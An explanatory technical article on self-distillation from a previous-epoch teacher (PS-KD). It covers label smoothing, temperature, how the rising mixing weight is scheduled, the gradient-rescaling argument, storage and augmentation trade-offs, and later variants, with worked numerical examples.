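# Self-distillation from a previous-epoch teacher: how it regularises training and how its mixing weight is scheduled

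## Background on labels, soft targets and self-distillation

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into kinds of animal. During training, a neural network receives labelled examples and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, so that its predictions come closer to the labels. In self-distillation, the training target combines the label with a prediction from a network of the same design, trained on the same data. In *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets*, Kim, Ji and colleagues (2020) took that prediction from the network being trained, as it stood one epoch (one pass over the training data) earlier, and increased its share of the target as training went on. Their method, progressive self-knowledge distillation (PS-KD), is the best-known example of a previous-epoch teacher.

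### Predictions, loss and gradient

For each input the network computes one number per class, the logits z_1, …, z_K. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The label becomes a vector y with 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class, which is a hard target (or "one-hot" target). Cross-entropy measures the mismatch between target and prediction:

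H(y, p) = −Σ_k y_k log p_k

With a hard target only the true class c contributes, and the loss is −log p_c. Training lowers the average loss by gradient descent: many small changes to the weights, each in the direction that reduces the loss. The derivative of log p_j with respect to z_k is 1 − p_k when j = k and −p_k otherwise, and the entries of y sum to one, so

∂H/∂z_k = p_k − y_k

With three classes, a prediction p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and a label for the first class, the gradient is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), so a step against it raises the first logit and lowers the other two. The 0.3 is the error probability γ = 1 − p_c, and the entries for the wrong classes sum to the same amount. The derivation also holds for a soft target, which spreads some probability over classes other than the true one.

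### Overconfidence and regularisation

With a hard target, the gradient vanishes only at p_c = 1, which no finite logits can reach. Widening the gap between the true logit and the rest therefore always lowers the loss, even after the network classifies every training example correctly. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) describes two resulting problems. The first is overfitting, a close fit to the training examples that does not carry over to new ones. The second is that large logit gaps, together with a gradient that never exceeds 1 in size, make the network slow to adapt. Measures against overfitting are called regularisation. Common ones are weight decay, which penalises large weights, and dropout, which switches off random units during training.

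Accuracy does not measure overconfidence, so other metrics are needed. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −log p_c over a set of examples, usually held out from training. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence, which is the probability of the predicted class. It then averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by its number of examples. For example, if a network makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 and 70 are correct, that bin has a gap of 0.1.

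Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared a small 5-layer network of 1998 design with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of tiny photographs in 100 classes. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The deep network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. They also tracked a 110-layer network during training. After a cut in the learning rate at epoch 250, its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its test NLL rose, so a network's classifications can improve while its probabilities get worse. Less weight decay was also associated with worse calibration, though the team did not claim to have shown causes. However, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some newer families of networks are both highly accurate and well calibrated.

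### Label smoothing

The simplest soft target mixes the label with the uniform distribution. Label smoothing, which the Inception paper introduced, replaces y by

(1 − α) y + α u, with u_k = 1/K for every class

The paper used α = 0.1 (it writes ε) on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The true class then has target 0.9001 and each other class 0.0001. The gradient is still prediction minus target, but it is now zero at finite logits, when the true logit exceeds each of the others by log 9001, about 9.1. Gradient descent shrinks any larger gap. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) similarly explains that hard targets let the true logit grow far above the others, while smoothing draws the difference towards a constant that depends on α.

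The uniform distribution is also a weakness of label smoothing, because it gives every wrong class the same small probability. *Learning with Retrospection* (2020) points out that the targets therefore don't reflect which classes resemble each other.

### Distillation and temperature

A trained network's output does contain information about how similar the classes are. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of a photograph of a BMW, to which a network may assign a very small probability of being a garbage truck, but a many times larger one than of being a carrot. The averaged predictions of many networks are usually better than those of any one of them, but running such an ensemble for many users takes a lot of computation. To compress the large model, called the teacher, Hinton et al. trained a small network, the student, to match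 its probabilities.

Many of those probabilities are too close to zero to have any effect on the loss. One handwritten 2 may get probability 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and another 2 the reverse, which says a good deal about the shapes of the two digits. Distillation brings such differences into view by dividing all logits by a temperature τ before the softmax:

p_k(τ) = exp(z_k/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j/τ)

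Dividing the logits by a temperature τ raises every ratio between two probabilities to the power 1/τ. At τ = 3, a class with a millionth of the top class's probability moves to a hundredth of it, and a class with a billionth moves to a thousandth.

Write p for the student's prediction and q for the teacher's. The student's loss has one term for the label and one for the teacher:

L = (1 − α) H(y, p) + α τ² H(q(τ), p(τ))

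The mixing weight α is the teacher's share of the loss, and the label's share is 1 − α. The factor τ² keeps this balance stable when the temperature changes. The gradient of H(q(τ), p(τ)) with respect to logit k is (p_k(τ) − q_k(τ))/τ, and at high temperature the numerator also shrinks roughly as 1/τ, so without the factor the teacher's gradient would shrink roughly as 1/τ². Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the label term, which means α well above one half.

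### At temperature 1, one target replaces two terms

At τ = 1 both terms contain the same student probabilities, and cross-entropy is linear in its target. The terms therefore merge:

(1 − α) H(y, p) + α H(q, p) = −Σ_k [(1 − α) y_k + α q_k] log p_k = H((1 − α) y + α q, p)

At temperature τ = 1, training on the label and the teacher together is the same as training on a single soft target. In the three-class example, if the teacher predicts q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and α = 0.5, the mixed target is (0.8, 0.15, 0.05). When the student predicts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the gradient is (−0.1, 0.05, 0.05), and its true-class component is a third as large as with the hard target. At other temperatures, the two terms contain different student probabilities and do not merge. Hinton and colleagues considered putting the labels into the soft targets and found two separate terms better, but at τ = 1 the two approaches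 are equivalent.

If q is 1/K for every class and every input, the mixed target is the same as in label smoothing. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization* (Yuan, Tay and colleagues, 2019) describes label smoothing as distillation from a virtual teacher with chance accuracy (1% on CIFAR-100), and distillation as label smoothing with a learned distribution in place of the uniform one. In the paper, the teacher's term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, H(q, p) − H(q, q), which has the same gradient as the cross-entropy H(q, p) because H(q, q) does not depend on the student. The shared form of the loss leaves open whether a learned distribution, which differs from one example to the next, helps for the same reason as a uniform one.

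### The puzzle of self-distillation

*Born-Again Neural Networks* (Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues, 2018) tested distillation between networks of the same size, rather than from a large teacher to a small student. They trained a network to convergence, then trained a second network with the same architecture, from a new random seed, both to predict the labels and to match the first network's output. The second network had lower validation error on image classification and language modelling. An earlier precedent, Breiman and Shang's "born-again trees" (1996), fitted a single decision tree to the predictions of many trees.

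The result is odd because the student gets no new data and its teacher has no extra capacity, so an ordinary training run could already have learned whatever is in the teacher's predictions. Furlanello and colleagues considered two explanations. The probabilities of the wrong classes may carry useful information about similarity between classes, or the teacher's confidence may weight each example, so that doubtful examples count for less. Yuan and colleagues argued that soft targets also regularise the student, even when they carry poor information about similarity, and that this regularisation matters at least as much.

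Furlanello and colleagues repeated the born-again procedure over several generations and got further gains by averaging the successive models. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) tried this with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and found that the average performed worse than an ensemble of networks trained independently from scratch, at each of three mixing weights. This weakens the case for training successive generations to build an ensemble, but it doesn't affect the claim that a single student can beat its teacher.

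### Where the different teachers come from

Mixing labels with a model's own predictions began in part as a remedy for wrong labels. In *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014) blended each label with the network's current prediction, reasoning that predictions become more reliable as the network improves. Their β is the label's weight, so α = 1 − β. The teacher is the current student, so the loss becomes (1 − α) H(y, p) + α H(p, p). The second term contains the prediction's entropy, a measure of its spread. Minimising it makes the network more confident, whereas label smoothing makes it less confident. If the current prediction is instead treated as a fixed target, the gradient with respect to the logits is (1 − α)(p − y), which is the ordinary gradient scaled down. A teacher adds information of its own only if its predictions differ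 from the student's, because it is an older copy, is subject to different noise or was trained from a different random seed.

Averaging over time came from semi-supervised learning, where most examples have no label. Laine and Aila (2016), in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, kept a running average of the network's past predictions for each example and penalised the squared difference between that average and the current prediction. The penalty's weight was zero in the first epoch, when there were no past predictions, and then increased. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, instead kept a running average of the network's weights and updated it after every training step, because updating the targets only once per epoch is slow on a large dataset. They also described the main hazard of all such schemes, confirmation bias. The network generates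 its own targets, which may be wrong, and giving them too much weight prevents it from learning anything new. Both papers use α for the decay rate of the running average, not for the mixing weight.

Aghajanyan (2016), in *Soft Target Regularization*, applied a running average of the network's predictions to fully labelled data. The motivation was that a network confuses similar classes early in training, such as German and Belgian Shepherds, and overfitting begins as these signs of similarity disappear. In the experiments on digits and CIFAR-10, the network trained on the labels alone for two epochs, then on (1 − α) y plus α times the running average, with α = 0.5 (γ in the paper). Without the averaging, and with targets recomputed every epoch, the method uses a previous-epoch teacher with a constant mixing weight.

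Because each generation of born-again training takes a full run, another line of work looked for the teacher inside a single run. *Snapshot Distillation* (Yang, Xie and colleagues, 2018) raised and lowered the learning rate in cycles and used the last snapshot of each cycle as the teacher for the whole of the next. This took about a third more training time than an ordinary run. A teacher should be both accurate and different from the student. The snapshot is accurate because it comes from the end of a cycle, and the jump in learning rate that follows makes the student differ from it. *Long Short-Term Sample Distillation* (2020) chose a snapshot separately for each example and combined an older teacher with a recent one.

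Kim and colleagues shortened the interval to one epoch, as did *Learning with Retrospection*. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Distillation from the Last Mini-Batch for Consistency Regularization*, shortened it to a single training step. Half of each mini-batch (the small group of examples used for one weight update) reappears in the next one, and the network's predictions from the previous step serve as soft targets for those examples. They objected that epoch-level methods need either memory for an old copy of the network or disk space for its predictions, and that the resulting targets don't reflect what the network learned in the most recent steps.

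| Teacher | Example | Age of the teacher | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finished earlier run | Born-again networks, Furlanello and colleagues | One complete run | A further full run for each student |
| A snapshot from the same run | Snapshot distillation, Yang and colleagues | Up to one learning-rate cycle | A stored copy of the network, about a third more time |
| The previous epoch | PS-KD, Kim and colleagues | One epoch | A stored copy of the network, or all its predictions on disk |
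| The last mini-batch | Last-mini-batch distillation, Shen and colleagues | One training step | Stored predictions for half a mini-batch |
| A running average of predictions | Temporal ensembling, Laine and Aila; SoftTarget, Aghajanyan | Many epochs, the latest counting most | One stored prediction per example |
| A running average of weights | Mean Teacher, Tarvainen and Valpola | Many steps, the latest counting most | A second copy of the network |

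The ages in the table are given in two units, rounds and epochs. A round is a complete training run whose finished model teaches the next run, as in born-again networks. In the CIFAR-100 experiments of Kim and colleagues, one run lasts 300 epochs, and the teacher changes after every epoch. Researchers usually keep α constant for the whole run when the teacher never changes. When the teacher improves along with its student, α can change too, and α_t is its value at epoch t. The network trains on the hard labels alone at α = 0 and on the teacher's predictions alone at α = 1.

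## How the previous epoch's model is used as a teacher

PS-KD adds two steps to an ordinary training loop. At the end of each epoch, the program saves either a frozen copy of the network or the network's predicted probabilities for each training example. During the next epoch, it mixes the previous epoch's probabilities into the labels. The architecture, optimiser and learning rate stay the same, and the finished classifier runs like one trained on hard targets.

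### The algorithm

Write P_t(x) for the network's prediction on input x during epoch t, and T for the number of epochs. The target at epoch t is

(1 − α_t) y + α_t P_{t−1}(x)

and the loss is the cross-entropy between this target and P_t(x). The temperature is 1, so one soft target does the work of two loss terms. The mixing weight rises in a straight line:

α_t = α_T · t/T

This version keeps a copy of the network in memory:

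```
teacher = none
for t = 1 to T:
    α = α_T * t / T
    for each mini-batch (x, y):        # y is one-hot
        x = augment(x)                 # random crop, flip
        p = softmax(network(x))
        if teacher is none:
            target = y
        else:
            q = softmax(teacher(x))    # a constant: no gradient
            target = (1 - α) * y + α * q
        loss = mean over batch of -sum_k target_k * log p_k
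        update network by gradient descent on loss
    teacher = frozen copy of network
```

On CIFAR-100, Kim and colleagues set α_T = 0.8, so the teacher's share grows by about 0.0027 an epoch over the 300 epochs. It reaches 0.4 at epoch 150, when the learning rate drops to a tenth, and 0.6 at epoch 225, when the rate drops again. They found this value with an 18-layer network, holding out a tenth of the training images for validation, and kept it for every other network on that dataset. They used α_T = 0.3 over 90 epochs on ImageNet and 0.7 over 150 epochs for machine translation.

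At t = 1, the formula requires P_0, the prediction of a network that has not yet trained. The pseudocode uses the hard target instead. One could also use the untrained network's output, which is usually close to uniform, and the first epoch would then be label smoothing with α = 0.0027. On CIFAR-100, that lowers the true class's target from 1 to 0.9974, so the choice hardly matters. It would matter a great deal with a constant α of 0.8, because the same uniform teacher would lower the target to about 0.21.

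### A worked target

Take three classes, a label for the first, (1, 0, 0), and a prediction from the previous epoch of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). With α = 0.4 the target is

0.6 · (1, 0, 0) + 0.4 · (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) = (0.84, 0.12, 0.04)

Label smoothing at the same strength gives about (0.73, 0.13, 0.13). Unlike that target, the PS-KD target reflects that the second class is three times as plausible as the third for this particular example.

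The amount of smoothing also depends on the example. PS-KD lowers the true class's target by α times the probability the teacher gave the wrong classes, here 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.16. If the previous prediction had been (0.98, 0.015, 0.005), the target would be (0.992, 0.006, 0.002), which is almost a hard label. Label smoothing would still give the true class 0.73.

A wrong teacher does little harm while α is small. Suppose the first class is the label and the previous prediction was (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). At α = 0.4 the target is (0.68, 0.28, 0.04), and the labelled class still has the highest probability. At α = 0.8 the target is (0.36, 0.56, 0.08), and the network trains towards the wrong class. A wrong class overtakes the labelled one in the target when the teacher gives it a probability more than (1 − α)/α higher than the labelled class. This cannot happen until α passes one half, which on the CIFAR-100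 schedule is at epoch 188. If the label is a mistake, the change corrects it. Otherwise it is the confirmation bias that Tarvainen and Valpola described.

### Why the last epoch, and why a rising weight

Any earlier epoch could supply the teacher, but Kim and colleagues chose epoch t − 1 because they expected it to offer the "most valuable information among the candidates", meaning that the latest finished model is normally the best so far. They ruled out epoch t itself, where teacher and student would be identical. Yang and colleagues' requirement that a teacher should also differ from its student favours older models, and Kim and colleagues do not weigh the two considerations against each other in the PS-KD paper.

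The number of weight updates in an epoch also varies by dataset, from about 390 on CIFAR-100 to about 4,700 on ImageNet at the paper's batch sizes. Kim and colleagues worried that the ImageNet teacher might be out of date. They report that the method helped anyway, and they expected a larger gain from a teacher half an epoch old. This is an easy change if the teacher is kept in memory, because the program can refresh the copy at any interval.

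They increase α during training because they treat it as the degree of trust in the teacher, and a network a few epochs into training predicts poorly and should have little weight. They also considered stepwise and exponential growth, but chose linear growth because it adds only one number to tune, α_T. The published version adds a second argument for a small α early in training, based on the size of the gradient on easy and hard examples.

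*What Do Students Learn?* (2026) also addresses unstable early predictions, but with a different schedule. Training starts with hard targets only, then gradually switches to soft ones. The soft targets come from the network's confusion matrix, a table of how often it mistakes each class for each other class, averaged over past epochs. The table is small, with 10,000 entries on CIFAR-100, but all images of a class share one soft target, so a dog that looks like a wolf gets the same target as one that looks like a fox.

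### A second network in memory, or predictions on disk

The pseudocode runs every mini-batch through two networks. Shen and colleagues count two forward passes (computing predictions) and one backward pass (computing gradients) per batch, whereas ordinary training has one of each. If a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, a common rule of thumb, training takes about a third longer. Memory use less than doubles, because the frozen copy needs no gradients. For the 152-layer network that Kim and colleagues trained on ImageNet, which has roughly 60 million weights, the copy's weights take up about 240 MB at 4 bytes each.

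The alternative is to save each example's probabilities during epoch t − 1 and read them back during epoch t. This needs no second network and no extra forward pass. The program has to store them by example number, because the order of the examples changes every epoch. One table is enough for the whole run, as long as the program reads an example's old entry before writing the new one. At 4 bytes a number, the sizes are:

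| Dataset | Training examples | Numbers per example | Size of the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 100 | 20 MB |
| ImageNet | 1.2 million | 1,000 | about 5 GB |

Translation needs much more storage, since the network predicts a distribution over its whole vocabulary for every token (a word or piece of a word). One of the paper's datasets has 191,000 sentence pairs. Assuming 25 tokens a sentence and a vocabulary of 10,000, the saved predictions would take about 190 GB. Kim and colleagues called storage nearly impossible in such cases, and kept the previous network in GPU memory for both this dataset and ImageNet.

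Most of those numbers are close to zero, so the table can be made smaller. *Soft Label Pruning and Quantization for Large-Scale Dataset Distillation* (2026), a paper on compressing large training sets into small synthetic ones, describes keeping only the largest few logits of each soft label. Doing the same here with the top five of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, at 6 bytes for each value and its class number, would shrink the 5 GB to 36 MB. The target would be cruder, with no information about the other 995 classes.

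The two implementations also differ in the age of the teacher. A copy made at the end of epoch t − 1 is half an epoch old on average when the student uses it, and at most one epoch old. Saved predictions are one epoch old on average and can be almost two epochs old, because an example may come up early in one epoch and late in the next.

### Random augmentation

The formula uses the same x for teacher and student, but random augmentation usually gives them different views of the same image. On CIFAR-100, the training program pads each 32 × 32 image by 4 pixels on every side, cuts out a random 32 × 32 window and mirrors it half the time, which gives 81 possible windows and 162 possible views. A saved prediction therefore almost always comes from a different view than the one in the current batch. On ImageNet, crops also vary in size, so the teacher's crop may have contained a whole dog and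 the student's mostly grass.

Keeping a copy of the teacher in memory avoids the mismatch, because the program can pass the same crop to both networks, as the pseudocode does. The target then includes the teacher's uncertainty about the grass. *Knowledge distillation recipes*, a tutorial for the deep learning library Keras, also uses the same crop for both networks when distilling from a separate teacher, to keep the teacher consistent with the student.

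Saving a record of each crop with its prediction would help PS-KD only if the student trained on the same crop again, which would defeat the purpose of random augmentation.

Still, the mismatch may not be harmful. Kim and colleagues describe a method by Xu and Liu that deliberately makes two distorted copies of each image and trains the network to give them similar internal features. Saved predictions have a similar effect, since the student learns to predict for one crop what the network predicted for another. Kim and colleagues chose between the two implementations by efficiency, so their results on different datasets quite possibly come from slightly different methods.

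Stronger augmentation makes saved predictions harder to reuse. Cutout blanks out a random square of the image, 8 × 8 pixels in these experiments. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the two labels in proportion, so an image that is 70% dog and 30% cat gets the target 0.7 dog and 0.3 cat. Training generates these images afresh at every step, and no saved prediction exists for a combination the network has never received.

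Kim and colleagues avoided the problem by assigning each example to PS-KD with probability one half, and otherwise to Cutout or CutMix, so only about half of each mini-batch has a previous-epoch teacher. Their combined results therefore describe a network trained with both regularisers, but never with both applied to the same image at once. A teacher kept in memory could have made a prediction for the mixed image, but they did not do this.

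Splitting also slightly complicates the use of saved predictions. An example that went to CutMix in epoch t − 1 has no ordinary prediction from that epoch, so the program must either run an extra forward pass or use an older prediction. If each example has a one-half chance of going to CutMix in each epoch, its latest ordinary prediction is two epochs old on average.

### Later variants

Several later methods also learn from the network's own past but use different parts of it. Shen and colleagues describe memory-replay distillation, which extends PS-KD by storing a series of old copies of the network instead of one. *VISTA* (2026) groups PS-KD with other methods that rely on past epochs, including self-adaptive training, which averages predictions over time and also reweights the examples. *Deep Probabilistic Supervision for Image Classification* (2025) lets the targets evolve independently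 of the original labels. By contrast, PS-KD always gives the original label a weight of at least 1 − α_T, which is 0.2 on CIFAR-100.

Kim, Suh and colleagues (2022), in *AI-KD* (a different group from the one behind PS-KD) add a second teacher. They first train a network of the same design on hard targets in the normal way. Then they train a new student on three sources at once, giving the label a weight of 0.6, the finished network 0.1 and the previous epoch's student 0.3. At temperature 1 these would merge into a single target:

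0.6 y + 0.1 P_pre(x) + 0.3 P_{t−1}(x)

where P_pre is the finished network's prediction. The paper keeps separate terms, each teacher with its own temperature, and gives fixed weights instead of a rising schedule. The two teachers have different jobs. The finished network is accurate from the first step, but copying it directly may change the student's weights too abruptly, and the previous-epoch teacher is there to steady the process.

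The method also uses a small extra network, a discriminator, which learns to tell the finished network's outputs from the student's, while the student learns to make the two hard to tell apart. This aims to match the overall distribution of the outputs without copying every probability exactly. Kim, Suh and colleagues say the main drawback is that the method needs a pre-trained model. It therefore loses one of the practical advantages of PS-KD, which needs only a single training run.

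In *A Layered Self-Supervised Knowledge Distillation Framework for Efficient Multimodal Learning*, Dahri, Memon and colleagues (2025) criticise PS-KD for using only the network's final output. Their method, LSSKD, attaches an extra classifier after each stage of the network. These classifiers receive every image in four rotations and predict the class and rotation together, which makes 400 possible answers on CIFAR-100. Each one trains on a mixture of the correct answer and its own prediction from the previous epoch, and the final classifier does the same with the ordinary 100 classes. Two more losses train the shallow classifiers to imitate the deepest extra one and bring each stage's internal features closer to those of the last layer.

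The extra classifiers are removed after training, so running the finished network takes no extra resources, but training it does. Saving the predictions of a single extra classifier on CIFAR-100 would take 50,000 × 4 × 400 numbers, or 320 MB, sixteen times the size of the table for PS-KD. Dahri and colleagues set α = 0.8 and describe no gradual increase. If α stays at 0.8 from the start, the poor predictions of the first epochs make up four fifths of the target, which the PS-KD schedule was meant to prevent.

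## What follows from the loss function alone

Some claims about PS-KD follow from the gradient of its loss alone. The gradient determines how strongly and in which direction each training example changes the network, and at what prediction the change stops. Experiments are needed to show whether the trained network classifies new images better.

### The gradient on each logit

For one training example, write p_t for the network's current prediction and p_{t−1} for its prediction one epoch earlier, which is the teacher. The gradient on a logit is the prediction minus the target, so with the PS-KD target it is

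∂L/∂z_k = p_{t,k} − (1 − α) y_k − α p_{t−1,k} = (1 − α)(p_{t,k} − y_k) + α (p_{t,k} − p_{t−1,k})

The first term pulls the prediction towards the label, and the second towards the network's own earlier prediction. In terms of the error probability γ, the two kinds of entry are:

- true class: −(γ_t − α γ_{t−1})
- wrong class k: p_{t,k} − α p_{t−1,k}

The wrong-class entries add up to γ_t − α γ_{t−1}. If none of them is negative, the absolute values of all entries add up to 2(γ_t − α γ_{t−1}). With a hard target the same sum is 2γ_t. Dividing one by the other gives the rescaling factor that Kim and colleagues derive, the share of its usual gradient that an example keeps:

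1 − α · γ_{t−1}/γ_t

Suppose the previous prediction was (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the current one is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the label is the first class and α = 0.4. The gradient is (−0.14, 0.08, 0.06), whereas with the hard target it would be (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). The absolute values sum to 0.28 and 0.6, and their ratio of 0.47 matches the formula.

### Which examples keep most of their gradient

At α = 0.4, an example that has stopped improving keeps 60% of its usual gradient, because its error probability is the same in both epochs. An example whose error probability was 1.2 times as large in the previous epoch keeps 52%. All gradients shrink, but those of slowly improving examples shrink least. Kim and colleagues call this hard example mining, reasoning that hard images improve slowly.

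| γ_{t−1}/γ_t | α = 0.1 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no improvement) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 1.2 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | gradient on the true class reverses |

Shrinking every gradient by the same factor would only be like lowering the learning rate, so the differences between rows matter more than the gradients' absolute sizes. The gradient of the example that has stopped improving grows relative to that of the example in the second row, by 2% at α = 0.1, 15% at α = 0.4, and a factor of five at α = 0.8.

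"Hard" has a narrow meaning here, because the factor depends on the relative change in the error probability γ, not on its level. At α = 0.4, an image whose γ falls from 0.002 to 0.001 counts as improving fast and keeps only 0.20 of its gradient. An image whose γ stays at 0.001 for two epochs keeps 0.60 of its already tiny gradient, the same fraction as an image that the network gets wrong every time.

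The formula also favours hard examples only when the teacher lags behind the student. Kim and colleagues took the idea of rescaling from *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation* (Tang, Shivanna and colleagues, 2020), which concluded instead that distillation gives more weight to examples on which the teacher is confident. At temperature 1 its factor is the same expression, with a separate teacher's error probability in place of γ_{t−1}. The paper assumed a teacher more confident than the student, as a larger, fully trained network usually is. If the student's error probability is 0.4 and the teacher's is 0.05, the example keeps 0.95 of its gradient at α = 0.4. If both are 0.4, it keeps 0.60. With a 56-layer teacher and a 20-layer student on CIFAR-100, Tang and colleagues found a clear positive correlation between the teacher's confidence in the true class and the factor.

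Kim and colleagues followed 100 CIFAR-100 images that were classified correctly fewer than 50 times in 300 epochs. On these images, models trained with PS-KD were less overconfident in their wrong predictions than models trained with the comparison methods. This fits the reweighting argument, but softer targets would lower confidence on such images even without reweighting.

### Where the conditions fail

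The derivation assumes that between epochs the true class never loses probability and no wrong class gains any, since the newer network predicts the training data better. This is reasonable on average but often false for single images. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, counted how often a network classified a training image correctly and then got it wrong the next time it came up. On CIFAR-10, only 31.3% of the images were learnt in all five training runs and forgotten in none. On handwritten digits the figure was 91.7%.

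The rescaling factor gives more weight to forgotten examples too. At α = 0.4, an example whose error probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8 keeps 0.75 of its gradient, more than an example whose error probability does not change. It is less clear whether this is desirable. When Toneva and colleagues gave random labels to 20% of the images, those images were the most forgotten, and all of them were forgotten. A method that favours examples the network fails to learn will therefore also favour some whose labels are wrong.

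The formula does need another condition, which is that no wrong-class entry is negative:

α ≤ min over wrong classes k of p_{t,k}/p_{t−1,k}

At α = 0.8, this means that no wrong class may lose more than a fifth of its probability in one epoch. CIFAR-100 has 99 wrong classes for each image, most of them with tiny probabilities that can easily change by a factor of two, so some class will probably break the condition for almost every image. When one does, its entry turns negative and the absolute values add up to more than the formula predicts. As long as α γ_{t−1} does not exceed γ_t, the exact sum is

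2(γ_t − α γ_{t−1}) + 2 Σ_k max(0, α p_{t−1,k} − p_{t,k})

where k runs over the wrong classes. Kim and colleagues' expression is therefore a lower bound on the size of the gradient. In the three-class example, suppose the current prediction were (0.7, 0.28, 0.02) instead. The gradient would be (−0.14, 0.16, −0.02), and the example would keep 0.53 of its usual gradient, not 0.47. A class with a probability of one in a million adds almost nothing to the sum, so most violations are harmless. The formula goes seriously wrong only when a main rival of the true class loses much of its probability at once.

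When α γ_{t−1} exceeds γ_t, the gradient on the true class reverses and the update lowers that class's logit. This requires the error probability to fall in one epoch by a factor of more than 1/α, which is 2.5 at α = 0.4 and 1.25 at α = 0.8. Cuts in the learning rate could well produce such falls. On the CIFAR-100 schedule, α is 0.4 at the first cut. If an image's error probability then drops from 0.3 to 0.1, its target for the true class is 0.88 while the network already predicts 0.9, so training pulls the prediction back towards 0.88. The reversal is brief because the improved network becomes the teacher in the next epoch, which raises the target to 0.96.

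Lee, Cheung and Zhang (2022) derived the gradient reversal for both true and wrong classes in *Adaptive Label Smoothing with Self-Knowledge in Natural Language Generation*, also assuming a teacher less confident than its student. They regard the reversal as a strong form of regularisation. The gradient on the true class shrinks most, and may reverse, where the student is already confident and much more so than its teacher.

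### How far this supports a rising weight

Kim and colleagues use the factor to argue that α should rise during training. Early on, predictions change quickly, so the condition on the wrong classes holds only if α is small. Later, the ratios γ_{t−1}/γ_t vary less between examples, so α must grow for hard examples to keep their advantage.

At α = 0.2, an example whose prediction has not changed since the previous epoch (a ratio of 1) keeps 0.80 of its gradient, and one with a ratio of 1.5 keeps 0.70. The first example's share is 14% larger. If the second example's ratio later falls to 1.1, the difference shrinks to 3% at α = 0.2, but raising α to 0.6 increases it to 18%.

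But this is a reason to raise α only if the advantage for hard examples is worth having, and the gradient does not show that it is. The gradient also gives no reason for a linear rise or a final value of 0.8, although a linear rise did better than constant weights in Kim and colleagues' own comparison. The ratios jump at the learning-rate cuts, so a schedule that kept to the condition would lower α there for an epoch or so, whereas the linear schedule keeps raising it.

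Lee and colleagues chose a separate α for each example from the current prediction:

α = 1 − H(p, p)/log K

where H(p, p) is the entropy of the prediction and log K is its largest possible value. A uniform prediction gives α = 0 and a completely confident one gives α = 1. With three classes, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) gives 0.27 and (0.98, 0.015, 0.005) gives 0.90. Because networks grow more confident as they train, α tends to rise without a schedule. One drawback is that confidence in a wrong class raises α just as much, which reduces the label's share exactly where a correct label is most needed.

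### From uniform to example-specific smoothing

The teacher's contribution to the target changes during training even if α is constant. At first it amounts to label smoothing, because the network's output is still almost uniform, and later it becomes specific to each example.

An untrained network whose outputs are close to uniform can still favour one class. *Initial Guessing Bias* (Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi, 2023) showed that an untrained network can assign nearly all its inputs to one class, depending on its design and on how the data are prepared. In a test on photographs of cats and dogs, using an untrained two-layer network with a common type of activation function and max pooling, most random initialisations put almost every photograph in the same class. This result concerns which class ranks first, not the size of its lead. A network that gives class 17 a probability of 0.012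 and every other class about 0.010 for every image assigns all images to class 17, but as a teacher it is still almost uniform.

The target takes α_t γ_{t−1} away from the true class. The error probabilities in this table are made up for illustration, and the weights are those of the CIFAR-100 schedule:

| Epoch | α_t | Teacher's error probability | Taken from the true class | The same with α = 0.8 throughout |
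|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.95 | 0.005 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.70 | 0.019 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.267 | 0.40 | 0.107 | 0.32 |
| 300 | 0.800 | 0.05 | 0.040 | 0.04 |

When the mixing weight rises over training, the early phase in which the teacher's predictions are nearly uniform has almost no effect on the targets. Smoothing is strongest somewhere in the middle of training, where it is comparable to ordinary label smoothing at 0.1. A constant weight of 0.8 smooths heavily early on, but this may still be useful, since Yuan and colleagues got better students even from a teacher trained for a single epoch, with an accuracy of 15%.

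*Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2020) uses a Bayesian argument to make the link to label smoothing precise. Each example has an unknown vector of class probabilities, and its label is one draw from that vector. A prior belief about the vector acts like extra, imaginary draws. If these are spread equally over all classes, the most probable vector minimises the label-smoothing loss. If they are spread according to a teacher's predictions, the loss it minimises is very close to the distillation loss. As the teacher's temperature goes to infinity, the spread becomes equal and distillation turns back into label smoothing.

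In this picture, a mixing weight α corresponds to α/(1 − α) imaginary draws for every real label. Label smoothing with α = 0.1 adds a ninth of a draw, and PS-KD at α = 0.8 adds four. The picture fits a previous-epoch teacher only loosely, because a prior should not depend on the label, but the teacher has already trained on that label. The teacher also changes every epoch. Zhang and Sabuncu have a similar reservation about one of their own methods, in which the prior changes at every training step.

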